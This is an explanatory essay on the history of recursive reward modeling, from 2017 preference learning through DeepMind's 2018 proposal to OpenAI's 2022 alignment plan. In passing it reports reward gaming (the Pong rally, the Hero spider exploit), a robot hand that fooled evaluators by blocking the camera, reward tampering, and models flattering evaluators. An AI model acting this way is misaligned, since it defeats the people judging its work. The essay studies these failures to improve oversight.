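# From DeepMind's recursive reward modeling (2018) to OpenAI's AI-assisted evaluation (2022)

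## Learned rewards and work that people cannot judge

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed way to train AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge by themselves. People first train AI systems on easier tasks, and those systems then help them judge the next, more capable one. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, proposed it in 2018. In 2022 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the GPT language models, built part of its alignment plan on it. (Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its users intend.)

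In the DeepMind paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed using a person's feedback to learn what they want, training an AI system toward it, and having already trained systems help where the person can no longer judge the results alone. They called this a research direction and warned readers not to take it for a plan that would achieve alignment if simply carried out.

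The second document, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, is a blog post of 24 August 2022 by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI since 2018. The three planned to train AI systems with human feedback, to train AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems, and eventually to have AI do most alignment research. Their main approach to AI-assisted evaluation was based on recursive reward modeling.

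### From reward functions to reward models

Both documents build on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, receives an observation (such as the current frame of a video game), takes an action (such as a joystick movement), and then receives the next observation. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The training algorithm changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total of these numbers.

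In a game, the score can serve as the reward function. Leike and colleagues pointed out that most useful work, such as answering email or running a business, has no score. An engineer can try to write a reward function by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a team there spent two hours writing one to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Their formula rewarded backward rotation, weighted by height and a few other quantities. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than one whose reward came from a person watching video clips.

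That other robot learned from a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to predict how good an outcome is. The model's score serves as the reward. Reward modeling means training a reward model on human feedback and using reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well on it.

To learn a backflip, the agent begins by moving at random. From time to time, the software shows a person two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the one that looks closer to a backflip. The person can also call a tie, or decline to compare, in which case the software drops the pair from the data. The software then adjusts the reward model until its scores agree as well as possible with all the choices so far. The agent practices for a long time, and the reward model scores every step without a person watching. Because the agent now moves differently, the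 person compares new clips. In practice, the comparing, fitting and practicing all run at the same time.

The fitting step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the rule that Christiano, Leike and colleagues used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over the steps of clip $A$. The predicted probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

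$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the model gives clip $A$ a total of 3 and clip $B$ a total of 2. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the model's probability that the person picks $A$ is $20.1/27.5$, or about 73%. Training reduces a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks $A$, the loss is about 0.31 and the model barely changes. If the person picks $B$, the loss is about 1.31, and training lowers the scores for whatever happens in $A$ and raises them for whatever happens in $B$. This correction is nearly three times as strong as the one made when the person picks $A$.

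The probability depends only on the gap between the totals, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before training the agent on them. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

They also allowed for human error. When the gap is large, such as 10, the plain formula gives the favored clip a 99.995% chance of being chosen, so one mistaken choice would produce a loss of about 10. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95% and reduces the loss from the same mistake to about 3.

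Learned rewards are useful because a person only has to recognize a good outcome. The agent learns how to move through reinforcement learning, so nobody has to demonstrate a backflip or know which joint should push at which moment. If judging is easier than doing, people can train agents to do things that they cannot do themselves.

### What the two laboratories built together

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI wrote the 2017 paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. They wanted to see whether the method could train large neural networks without taking an impractical amount of human time. They hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. A typical comparison took three to five seconds.

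On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons, without access to the real reward function, performed nearly as well as agents trained on that function. Teaching the backflip, for which no reward function existed, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never beat the first level. In Enduro, a racing game, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, apparently because the contractors rewarded any progress toward passing another car, while the score provided too little feedback early in training.

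The low cost of human feedback was perhaps the most important finding. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had reduced the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. By their estimate, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so asking for fewer comparisons would save little.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was a sequel, published in November 2018, the same month as the DeepMind paper on recursive reward modeling. It kept the preference formula but let the agent imitate recordings of human play before the comparisons began. This method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and was superhuman in two, although a program that knew the true score replaced the human judge in most of these runs. Leike and Legg were again among the authors,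 along with Amodei and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI. The two laboratories therefore shared people and a working method years before OpenAI wrote its plan.

They also knew early on how the method fails. If people stop giving feedback, the reward model can overrate situations that nobody has judged. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent in the tennis game Pong that learned to hit the ball back and forth forever, because the reward model, no longer receiving feedback, rated this above winning the point. The 2018 paper reprints a starker case from the Atari sequel. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its real game score collapsed. This is called reward hacking, and continued feedback partly remedies it, since a person who sees the endless rally can give it a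 low rating.

Reward modeling is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, when the system in training is a language model. The language model is the agent, and the reward model scores text. A person compares two answers to a question instead of two clips, as the contractors did. The language model has already learned to write from a large body of text, so it does not start from random behavior. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credited the 2017 paper with popularizing the method, which by then had become the main way companies adjusted large language models before release.

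### When the person judges wrongly

Continued feedback helps only if the person notices the problem. In one of the 2017 experiments, evaluators watched flat video of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object and judged its attempts. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it only looked as if it were grasping, and the evaluators did not notice. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth.

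This failure is instructive because every component worked. The person answered honestly, the reward model predicted the person's answers, and the agent scored well on the reward model. The 10% allowance for error would not have helped, because it covers random slips, which average out over many comparisons. The reward model cannot distinguish a mistake that every evaluator makes in the same way from a preference, and more comparisons only reinforce the mistake. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, because it searches for the highest-scoring behavior, and behavior that fools the evaluator can score very high.

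Leike and colleagues listed outcomes that are hard to judge and have no fix as simple as adding white lines to show depth. Some are extremely technical, such as a program in raw machine code. Others are too complex to take in, such as a corporate network or a folded protein, or have effects that appear much later, such as a new gene in an ecosystem. Four years later, OpenAI said RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate the work. Its examples were finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper. OpenAI thought people were still pretty good at judging what the models of 2022 did, but it expected that to change and worried that models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear.

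Casper and colleagues distinguished tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from fundamental ones, for which a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They classed carelessness, fatigue and a poor view of the outcome as tractable, and people's inability to evaluate hard tasks as fundamental. They could also point to cases that involved no superhuman machine, such as a 2022 study in which people missed security holes that AI coding assistants had put into their programs. This failure differs from the robot hand because all the information was on the screen.

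### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the general name for this difficulty and for the methods that address it. The term is older than both documents and at first had a more modest meaning. It comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents with machine learning systems. Christiano and Schulman both co-wrote that paper, and Schulman later co-wrote OpenAI's plan.

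Their running example was a robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about roughly how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Those signals diverge from the real aim. A robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt can do well by hiding the mess. It may also throw out a stray cellphone along with the candy wrappers, because asking people whether they have lost anything takes too long to do often.

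Amodei and colleagues framed this as a technical problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, though its performance on all of them counts. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random tenth of the episodes of a simple control task and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as when it sees the reward on all of them. One method they proposed was to train a reward model, which predicts the reward, and use its predictions on the remaining episodes. The 2017 paper can fairly be read as a successful answer to the 2016 problem.

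But it addresses a shortage of human judgments. In the office, a correct judgment is possible but takes a few hours, so the designers can obtain very few. In 2018 Leike and colleagues still understood scalable oversight in this sense, as training an agent on sparse human feedback, and described it as a narrower version of the problem they wanted to solve. By late 2022 the meaning had changed, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the term for the supervision of AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), includes both ideas and traces the problem to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

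The older half of the problem remains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both the 2016 and 2022 definitions, and reports no known literature on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research.

Still, the two problems need different remedies. If good judgments are expensive to collect, a model can learn from a few and predict the rest. But if a person would still get the answer wrong after several hours with the codebase, a model trained to predict that person's judgment will repeat the error. Leike and colleagues concluded that unaided people could not use reward modeling on such tasks, and that the solution was to improve people's ability to evaluate them.

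## The 2018 DeepMind proposal: agents that help people judge other agents

Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling in a short part of their 2018 paper, with two hypothetical examples and an analogy with logic. They reported no experiments with it.

### How the procedure works

The first agent, $A_1$, learns by ordinary reward modeling from a person who has no help. $A_1$ then helps the person judge the work of a second agent, $A_2$, which in turn helps the person judge $A_3$. In general, $A_{k-1}$ helps train $A_k$.

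The rest of the training method is the same as for the backflip. The assistant changes only what the person knows when judging. For example, Leike and colleagues suggested that it could supply background information, summarize large amounts of data, interpret what is happening inside $A_k$'s neural network, or solve a smaller problem that the person has split off from the main one.

Agent $A_{k-1}$ learns to help people judge $A_k$'s work. This is a different job from $A_k$'s own, so the numbering doesn't mark successive improvements at one task. Someone using the scheme would start planning from the hard task they want done. They would work out what help a person needs to judge it, then ask whether a person could judge that help alone. If not, the help needs its own assistant, and the planning continues until it reaches a task that a person can judge unaided. Training then runs in the opposite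 order, starting with that last task. For this to work, each assistant's task has to be simpler than the task it helps to judge, and its domain narrower.

Training the agents one after another is easiest to explain, but Leike and colleagues thought training them all together might make more sense in practice. An assistant that has only summarized published novels may do badly on the strange drafts of an agent still learning to write. If both train at once, the assistant practices on the kind of work it will have to report on. The agents could also share parameters (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts), or $A_1$ and $A_2$ could even be copies of one agent playing different sides of a game.

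With each step the person does a smaller share of the evaluation. Their feedback becomes coarser and more abstract, and they must leave more of the details to systems they have come to trust, because rechecking everything the assistant reports would use up the time it saves. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger ones at the next step.

### A novel and a research paper

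The proposal's first example was an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person training it by plain reward modeling has to read whole novels. If a novel has 100,000 words and the person reads 250 words a minute, comparing two novels takes over 13 hours. Making 5,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than were used for each Atari game, would take about 67,000 hours of reading, or 33 years of full-time work.

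An assistant could instead report on the plot, the spelling and grammar, the development of the characters and the flow of the prose. If each report is 500 words long, the person can compare two novels in 16 minutes. 5,000 comparisons then take about 1,300 hours, which is still a lot but a fiftieth of the original figure.

At the first level, the person trains $A_1$ to write the reports. Leike and colleagues argued that each report is simpler than a novel, since it covers one aspect of the book and is far shorter. Most educated people could write such a report, though not a good novel. To train the spelling check, the person reads one page and picks the better of two lists of corrections. The plot summary is harder to train, because the person has to know what happens in chapter 12 to notice that a summary has left out the murder there. They could begin with short stories, or with novels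 they have already read. They could also add a level below, where an assistant summarizes single chapters and the person checks those summaries against the text. The paper does not discuss this difficulty, although training the plot summary could use up much of the reading time that the assistants save.

At the second level, $A_2$ writes two novels. $A_1$ reports that the first has a tidy plot but a heroine whose motives change for no reason, and that the second has a believable heroine but a slow middle. The person prefers the second, and choices like this one train the reward model for $A_2$.

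This works only if the reports cover everything that matters. If none of them mentions whether the rules of magic stay the same from one chapter to the next, $A_2$ isn't penalized for inconsistent magic, and training can change that part of the book arbitrarily. Leike and colleagues hoped to use recursion here too. One agent would propose a list of aspects to check, and another would point out what the list leaves out. Alternatively, people could judge the list by real-world results, which for a novel might mean whether readers finish it.

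Their second example was an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a paper about them. Another agent reviews the paper, checking whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the text reports the results accurately, and whether the work is clear, interesting and new. The reviewing agent does more than save time. A person without the right training may not see that an experiment lacks a proper control group, however long they look at it, whereas any educated reader could have judged the novel, given 33 years.

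That makes the second example a better test of the idea, but it is also less complete. Somebody has to train the reviewing agent, and a person who cannot judge the paper may not be able to judge the review either. So the reviewer needs assistants of its own, which Leike and colleagues did not describe. They relied on the observation that judging research is often much easier than doing it, as in peer review.

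They also compared the scheme to a company. Each manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams, and adjusts their salaries. Managers in turn answer for their teams' performance, up to the chief executive. The user of the AI system teaches the employees their work, teaches the managers how to evaluate, and instructs the chief executive. If everyone is very competent, such a company can solve problems that no single person could solve, or even evaluate in a short time.

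### Assumptions, requirements and known problems

Leike and colleagues stated two assumptions, the first of which is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". Most people learn what others want, and machine learning has done well with other vague concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog in a picture, when given enough labeled examples.

Leike and colleagues supported this with a small proof that a correct reward function exists. A history is a complete record of an agent's actions and observations, and $H$ is the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If $H$ is not empty, one can define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. An agent that maximizes this reward behaves as intended. The proof is close to trivial, and they did not claim much for it. A reward model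 still has to be large enough to represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of feedback, and apply it correctly to new cases. Assumption 1 is that reward models can do this well enough.

Assumption 2 is that for many tasks people care about, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. "Easier" can mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike called this the central claim of reward modeling. The recursion also depends on it, because the assistant's task must be simpler than the task above it for each level to handle harder tasks than the last. If judging a task were as hard as doing it, the assistant would have to be as capable as the agent it helps to judge, and the recursion could not start.

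Leike and colleagues noted an exception to the assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding it. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so checking one can be just as hard. They thought the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to come up with. Researchers later ran many experiments on how often the assumption holds in practice.

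Leike and colleagues also set three requirements for any solution. It should be scalable, so that it keeps working for agents that surpass people in many areas. It should be economical, so that nobody has a reason to build an unaligned agent because it is cheaper or performs better. It should also be pragmatic, which meant working in practice without solving every safety problem. They wanted enough trust in AI systems to say with confidence that new ones are more aligned than current ones, and did not require complete trust.

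The paper then lists five challenges, which apply to reward modeling with or without recursion. One is that people may not be able to give enough feedback. Leike and colleagues saw some reason for hope, because an agent that is good at many real-world tasks may already have learned concepts such as cooperation and fairness, so people would need fewer examples to convey what they want. Another challenge is the distribution of feedback. A reward model that misjudges situations unlike those covered by the feedback can fail to steer the agent toward good outcomes it has never tried, or away from bad ones.

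Reward hacking, the third challenge, comes in two forms. The endless Pong rally was an example of reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward model. Leike gave the Future of Life Institute another example from the Atari game Hero, in which the player earns points for shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand next to a spider, start shooting and then turn away. The reward model gave it credit because the shot seemed about to hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could do it again. The other form is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World, for instance, has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues were more worried about reward gaming, which they called "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

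The other two challenges are unacceptable outcomes and the reward-result gap. A simulated robot can start over after any mistake, but a cooking robot has to learn not to use poisonous ingredients without ever trying them. Even with a perfect reward function, an agent may behave badly because its training stalled or it explored too little. One of the ten approaches the paper discusses for the five challenges is to train a model to block dangerous actions. People would have to know which actions are dangerous, and for that they might need assistants trained by recursive reward modeling.

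Leike and colleagues warned that their paper was not a plan for achieving alignment, and the warning seems to reflect real limits in the proposal. They described their aim as finding out whether reward modeling scales at all. They considered only one agent and one user, and did not address whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users against each other, or when an agent should disobey.

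Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the online forum LessWrong, thought this scope obscured a problem. Commenting on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the forum post that announced the paper, Dai pointed out that human judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations, and that a powerful AI could change the user's surroundings so much that their judgment became unreliable. Leike agreed that the problem was important and said DeepMind was thinking about it, but he considered it outside the paper's scope. He thought aligning one agent to one user was the hardest technical part.

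Dai did not accept the division. Suppose a user's preferences make sense in familiar situations but turn into random guesses everywhere else. Under a simple definition, an agent that follows those guesses in unfamiliar situations is still aligned with the user, and Dai expected many people to find that unacceptable. The objection seems to me stronger for recursive reward modeling than for plain reward modeling, because the assistants are meant to take the user into situations where the user has no experience.

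### The analogy with logic

Leike and colleagues explained the power of the recursion with an analogy that Irving and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2018. In plain reward modeling, an agent proposes something and a person checks it. This corresponds to the logical formula $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$, "there is an $x$ such that $\varphi(x)$ is true". The agent looks for $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ is the person's verdict on $x$, simplified to pass or fail.

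An assistant adds a second part, $\exists x \forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$, or "there is an $x$ such that for all $y$, $\varphi(x,y)$ is true". Leike gave the clearest illustration in the comments on Vika's post. One agent proposes a plan $x$. Another names the plan's largest weakness $y$. The person decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan on that basis. (Readers who compare the two texts should know that Leike swapped the labels. In the paper $A_2$ makes the proposal and $A_1$ assists, while in the comment $A_1$ proposes the plan and $A_2$ finds the weakness.)

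An example shows what the second agent contributes. An office has to move over a weekend, and there are three plans and three possible objections. Rain is forecast for Saturday, and a race will close the street that day.

| Plan | "The furniture will get wet" | "The elevator may break" | "The street is closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open truck, Saturday | fails | passes | fails |
| Covered truck, Saturday | passes | passes | fails |
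| Covered truck, Sunday | passes | passes | passes |

The statement "there is a plan that survives every objection" is true, because the Sunday plan does. A person working alone might have to check all nine combinations to find this out, but with the two agents, the person checks only one. If the planner offers the covered truck on Saturday, the critic mentions the closed street, the person confirms it, and the plan fails. The planner wins if its plan passes and the critic wins if it fails, so a good planner learns to offer the Sunday plan.

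The person may not know whether the closed street would stop the truck. A third agent could then answer the objection, perhaps by pointing out a side entrance. The statement becomes $\exists x \forall y \exists z.\,\varphi(x,y,z)$, meaning that there is a plan such that every objection has an answer. Each further level of assistance adds another "there is" or "for all".

Leike and colleagues drew two conclusions from this. The first concerns a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. Their example was a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. If 20 points are all connected to each other, there are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips. In an ordinary network, where many connections are missing, it can be very hard to find one that works, but checking a proposed trip takes only about 20 steps. Most computer scientists believe that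 some NP problems can't be solved quickly, and Leike and colleagues took this as support for Assumption 2. Second, they noted that mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations between "there is" and "for all", which suggested that the recursion could cover a very wide range of tasks.

The analogy's main limit, which Christiano pointed out in the same thread, is that it assumes every agent finds the best possible move, and trained agents do not. If the critic in the office example has learned to complain about the elevator every time, all three plans pass, including the two bad ones. The person also has to read each cell of the table correctly, and a false belief about the weather would make the result wrong, just as the flat video did for the robot hand. The mathematics therefore describes what ideal agents and a reliable judge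 could achieve together, but it cannot establish that real ones will achieve it.

OpenAI later trained language models to point out flaws in text. In December 2022, Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the results had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling.

### Amplification, expert reasoning and debate

Several related proposals appeared around the same time, and even their inventors did not always agree on the boundaries between them. The proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same question. Leike and colleagues used "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" to explain the imitation of expert reasoning, and the same question can illustrate the others.

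An expert estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. Denmark has 6 million people. If the expert guesses that each eats two pineapples a year and that a pineapple is stored for two weeks, the country eats 12 million pineapples a year and has about 460,000 at any moment. Researchers can train a model on many examples of such reasoning until it splits up new questions in the same way, answers the smaller questions and combines the answers. They can then run many copies at once, speed them up, or search the reasoning for contradictions and remove them.

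Christiano's more general scheme, iterated amplification, alternates between amplification and distillation. Amplification makes a system more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and having the system do each one. Distillation trains a new, faster system to match the result. In the pineapple case, a person could split up the question, have copies of the current system answer the three parts, and combine the answers. A new system then learns to answer such questions directly. In the next round, copies of the new system can answer questions of this size as parts of a larger one, such as how much fruit Denmark wastes in a year. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the method on algorithmic problems and reported that it learned complex behavior efficiently without an external reward function.

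In the discussion under Vika's post, Christiano explained why the result might be aligned. The process starts with something aligned, and the hope is that both operations preserve alignment. For distillation, he said this requires the expert doing the training to be "smart enough" relative to the system being trained. He liked the scheme because it splits one hard problem into two that look easier, though he expected one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

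In recursive reward modeling, people split up the evaluation, and the agent decides for itself how to do the task. To estimate the number of pineapples, it might use import records, call supermarkets or do something no expert would have thought of. It then hands in a number and perhaps a report. The assistant checks the import records and tells the person that the agent has counted canned fruit, and the person marks the answer down. A forum reader had missed that only the evaluation is split up, and asked how the method would add 1, 2, 3 and 4 by splitting the sum into parts. Leike replied that the example sounded like the imitation of expert reasoning.

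In debate, two copies of an agent argue in front of a person. One claims that there are 460,000 pineapples and the other claims 12 million. They take turns making short statements. The first points out that 12 million is a year's supply and that fresh pineapples would rot long before the year is over. After a set number of turns, the person picks the copy that made the most true and useful statements, so one copy's gain is the other's loss. The method assumes that telling the truth is easier for an agent than lying, because an opponent can expose a lie. In an early experiment with images of handwritten digits, debating agents improved the accuracy of a judge program that saw only a few pixels. Leike and colleagues found this promising but asked whether telling the truth would still be easier than lying where facts are hard to check, and whether people could judge fairly between debaters who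 were very good at persuasion and deception.

Leike's planner and critic are similar to debate. He acknowledged this but said that in recursive reward modeling the person is more closely involved, the judgments need not be pass or fail, and the agents can do things other than exchange text.

Recursive reward modeling is somewhat less transparent than imitating expert reasoning. If a model reasons in steps that an expert taught it, people can follow those steps, and Leike and colleagues expected this to earn more trust. A person using recursive reward modeling can also comment on how an agent reached its result, but may find this difficult if the agent's workings are obscure. The advantage is that the agent is not limited to what an expert would do. Leike's favorite example was Move 37, which no human would have played and which turned around a game of Go for DeepMind's program AlphaGo against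 the champion Lee Sedol. Which method takes fewer resources to reach a given level of performance depends on how good the expert's reasoning is and on whether Assumption 2 holds for the task.

Researchers continued to treat the proposals as separate. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, listed iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling among the major proposals. He assessed each on whether it trains toward the right objective, whether the trained system would pursue it, and whether the training and the resulting performance could compete with less careful methods.

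### Was the idea new?

Under Vika's post, Wei Dai also asked whether the DeepMind agenda was simply a part of Christiano's, and linked to a post in which Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that Christiano's ideas would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind did not seem to have a separate approach.

"I'm not entirely sure," Leike answered. While developing recursive reward modeling, his team had taken amplification to mean something quite different, which the paper calls imitating expert reasoning. They chose that name after talking to Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, another researcher in the area. Leike now understood amplification so broadly that it included debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo, and he could not easily say what it excluded. He passed the question on to Christiano.

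Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling fits his framework, but that as far as he knew its inventors had reached it "mostly independently". He disagreed with Leike about debate, which does not have the two alternating operations. But he and Irving both believed that debate and iterated amplification would probably either both work or both fail. He said he had meant his framework as a tool for analysis, not as a claim to everything that fits it, and he hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit.

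Dai was right on the narrow point. By 2017 Christiano had described a loop in which a person's feedback trains a fast agent, the person makes better decisions by consulting that agent thousands of times, and those decisions provide the feedback for the next agent. Leike and colleagues described their method as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling where other versions use imitation or supervised learning, and they thanked Christiano for detailed comments. Christiano and Leike had also written the 2017 paper on human preferences together, so "independently" cannot mean that they worked in isolation.

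In Christiano's loop, the person and the assistants together should be more capable than the agent in training, which learns only tasks that this team could do itself. Leike and colleagues needed the team only to recognize good work. This weaker requirement lets the agent outperform its judges, but it makes the method depend on Assumption 2, that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior.

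Much of the work on amplification and debate was about systems that answer questions. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that people would want to build agents anyway, and that alignment research had to cover more than question answering. He wanted a method for anything a person can do on a computer with a mouse and keyboard, including choosing which links to click and which characters to type in an email.

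## From game-playing agents to language models, 2019–2021

In December 2019, a year after the DeepMind paper, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modeling was "basically only in the idea stage". His team had trained many agents by plain reward modeling and was teaching agents to follow written instructions in 3D worlds, which he considered much harder than Atari games. It had not yet trained an agent to help a person judge another agent. OpenAI published a large experiment of this kind in 2021, using a language model instead of a game-playing agent.

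### Why the recursion was hard to test

Leike explained that a good test task has to be too difficult for a person to judge without an assistant, but easy enough for current agents to do. Few tasks in 2019 met both conditions.

One way around this was to use chess. The experimenters would pretend that no program can recognize a checkmate, and ask an amateur to decide by looking at the board. One agent would color the squares under threat, making a checkmate much easier to spot. A second agent would learn to play from the amateur's verdicts. Leike doubted this was worth doing. Machines could already play chess, and plain reward modeling could handle the coloring and the playing as two separate tasks. The experiment would show how well the second agent learns when some verdicts are wrong, but he thought easier experiments could also show that.

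He preferred to study the parts first, because nobody could build a tree of agents if a single level of reward modeling did not work. His team had done little work on how the errors of one level affect the next.

The interview also described how a person would run the scheme. Suppose an agent designs a computer chip whose layout nobody can fully understand. An expert lists the properties that matter, such as speed and heat, and trains an assistant to help evaluate each one. One assistant might write a document on the chip's thermal properties while another produces a benchmark result, and the expert combines these into a verdict. A reward model learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and assistants, so that the assistants don't all have to be run on everything the main agent does.

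Leike expected experts to split up the evaluation by hand for perhaps three to five levels. Beyond that, people would no longer know how to divide the work and agents would have to propose the divisions, which he called "very, very far future stuff".

Leike also had doubts about some tasks. A person can judge whether a book of moral philosophy is new, interesting and intuitively plausible, but real progress in the field should change the reader's values for the better, and he did not know how anyone would evaluate that. He also considered it an open question whether training could produce a model that internally pursues a goal other than the one it was meant to learn.

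According to Leike, projects at OpenAI and at Ought, a research organization that studied how to split up reasoning, had much in common with recursive reward modeling. Unlike his own team's work, they focused on question answering and on fine-tuning language models (training existing models further for a particular purpose).

### The work already under way at OpenAI

Just over a year later, in early 2021, Leike joined OpenAI after four years at DeepMind (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). By then, Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI had worked on the same problem for years. In 2018 they had published papers on iterated amplification and, with Irving, on debate, and they had since applied reward modeling to language models.

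In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize posts from the social network Reddit, whose users often add a short summary of their own. OpenAI chose this task because it is hard to define a good summary without asking people, according to its *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Labelers, the people OpenAI hired to write and compare texts, preferred the model's summaries to those of the Reddit users. This was a fairly low standard because the Reddit summaries are often poor, as Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The model also summarized news articles well without any training on news. Leike was not an author of the 2020 paper, but in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* he called it the first convincing proof that RLHF works on language models.

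Two OpenAI experiments in 2021 continued this work. One was on summarizing books, and Leike and Christiano managed its team. Jeffrey Wu and colleagues named both iterated amplification and the 2018 DeepMind paper as direct inspirations for it. The other was *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Christiano and Beth Barnes suggested the project, and Leike's only recorded contribution was joining discussions. Wu worked on both experiments, and Schulman was one of WebGPT's four leaders.

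Wu and Schulman later wrote the August 2022 plan with Leike. Its section on AI-assisted evaluation therefore has more than one source, though it names recursive reward modeling as the main one. Several of the same people also trained InstructGPT, the RLHF model that OpenAI deployed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

### What pretrained language models changed

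Both 2021 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was pretrained, meaning it had learned to write before people gave it any feedback.

For reward modeling, the main difference between game-playing agents and language models is the starting point of training. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike recalled that a few years earlier, researchers had expected advanced AI to come from agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would learn to survive and win but would learn very little about people, so someone would have to teach them what people care about. Language models come "preloaded" with much of this knowledge.

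Nakano and colleagues made a reward model from a language model that had already learned to imitate people answering questions. They removed its last layer, which chooses the next word, and trained it to produce a single number instead. The preference formula was the same as in 2017. The comparisons now only had to teach the model which answers people prefer, not what a question or a good explanation is.

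Leike and colleagues had hoped for something like this in 2018. They noted that existing prose and video contain a lot of information about human intentions, and suggested either pretraining on it or paying people to annotate it. They estimated that the feature-length films in the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours, and that annotating them all would cost about $50 million if each hour of film took ten hours of work paid at $10 an hour. OpenAI got a great deal from text without any such annotation.

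WebGPT still needed a lot of human feedback. Its reward models learned from around 16,000 comparisons, about three times as many as each Atari game had required in 2017, although answering arbitrary questions is a much broader task than playing Qbert.

Language models also simplified the assistant's job. In the chip example, each assistant might need different training and produce a different kind of output, but a language model can write a plot summary, a list of errors or a review for the person to read. One model could also fill several roles, as Leike and colleagues had suggested. Wu and colleagues tried separate models for the lower and higher levels of their summaries, found that a single model worked better, and used one at every level from then on.

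Most of this work also dropped the simulated environment. A summarizer receives a passage, writes a summary and gets a score, and then the episode ends. Its actions are the tokens it writes, which are words or pieces of words.

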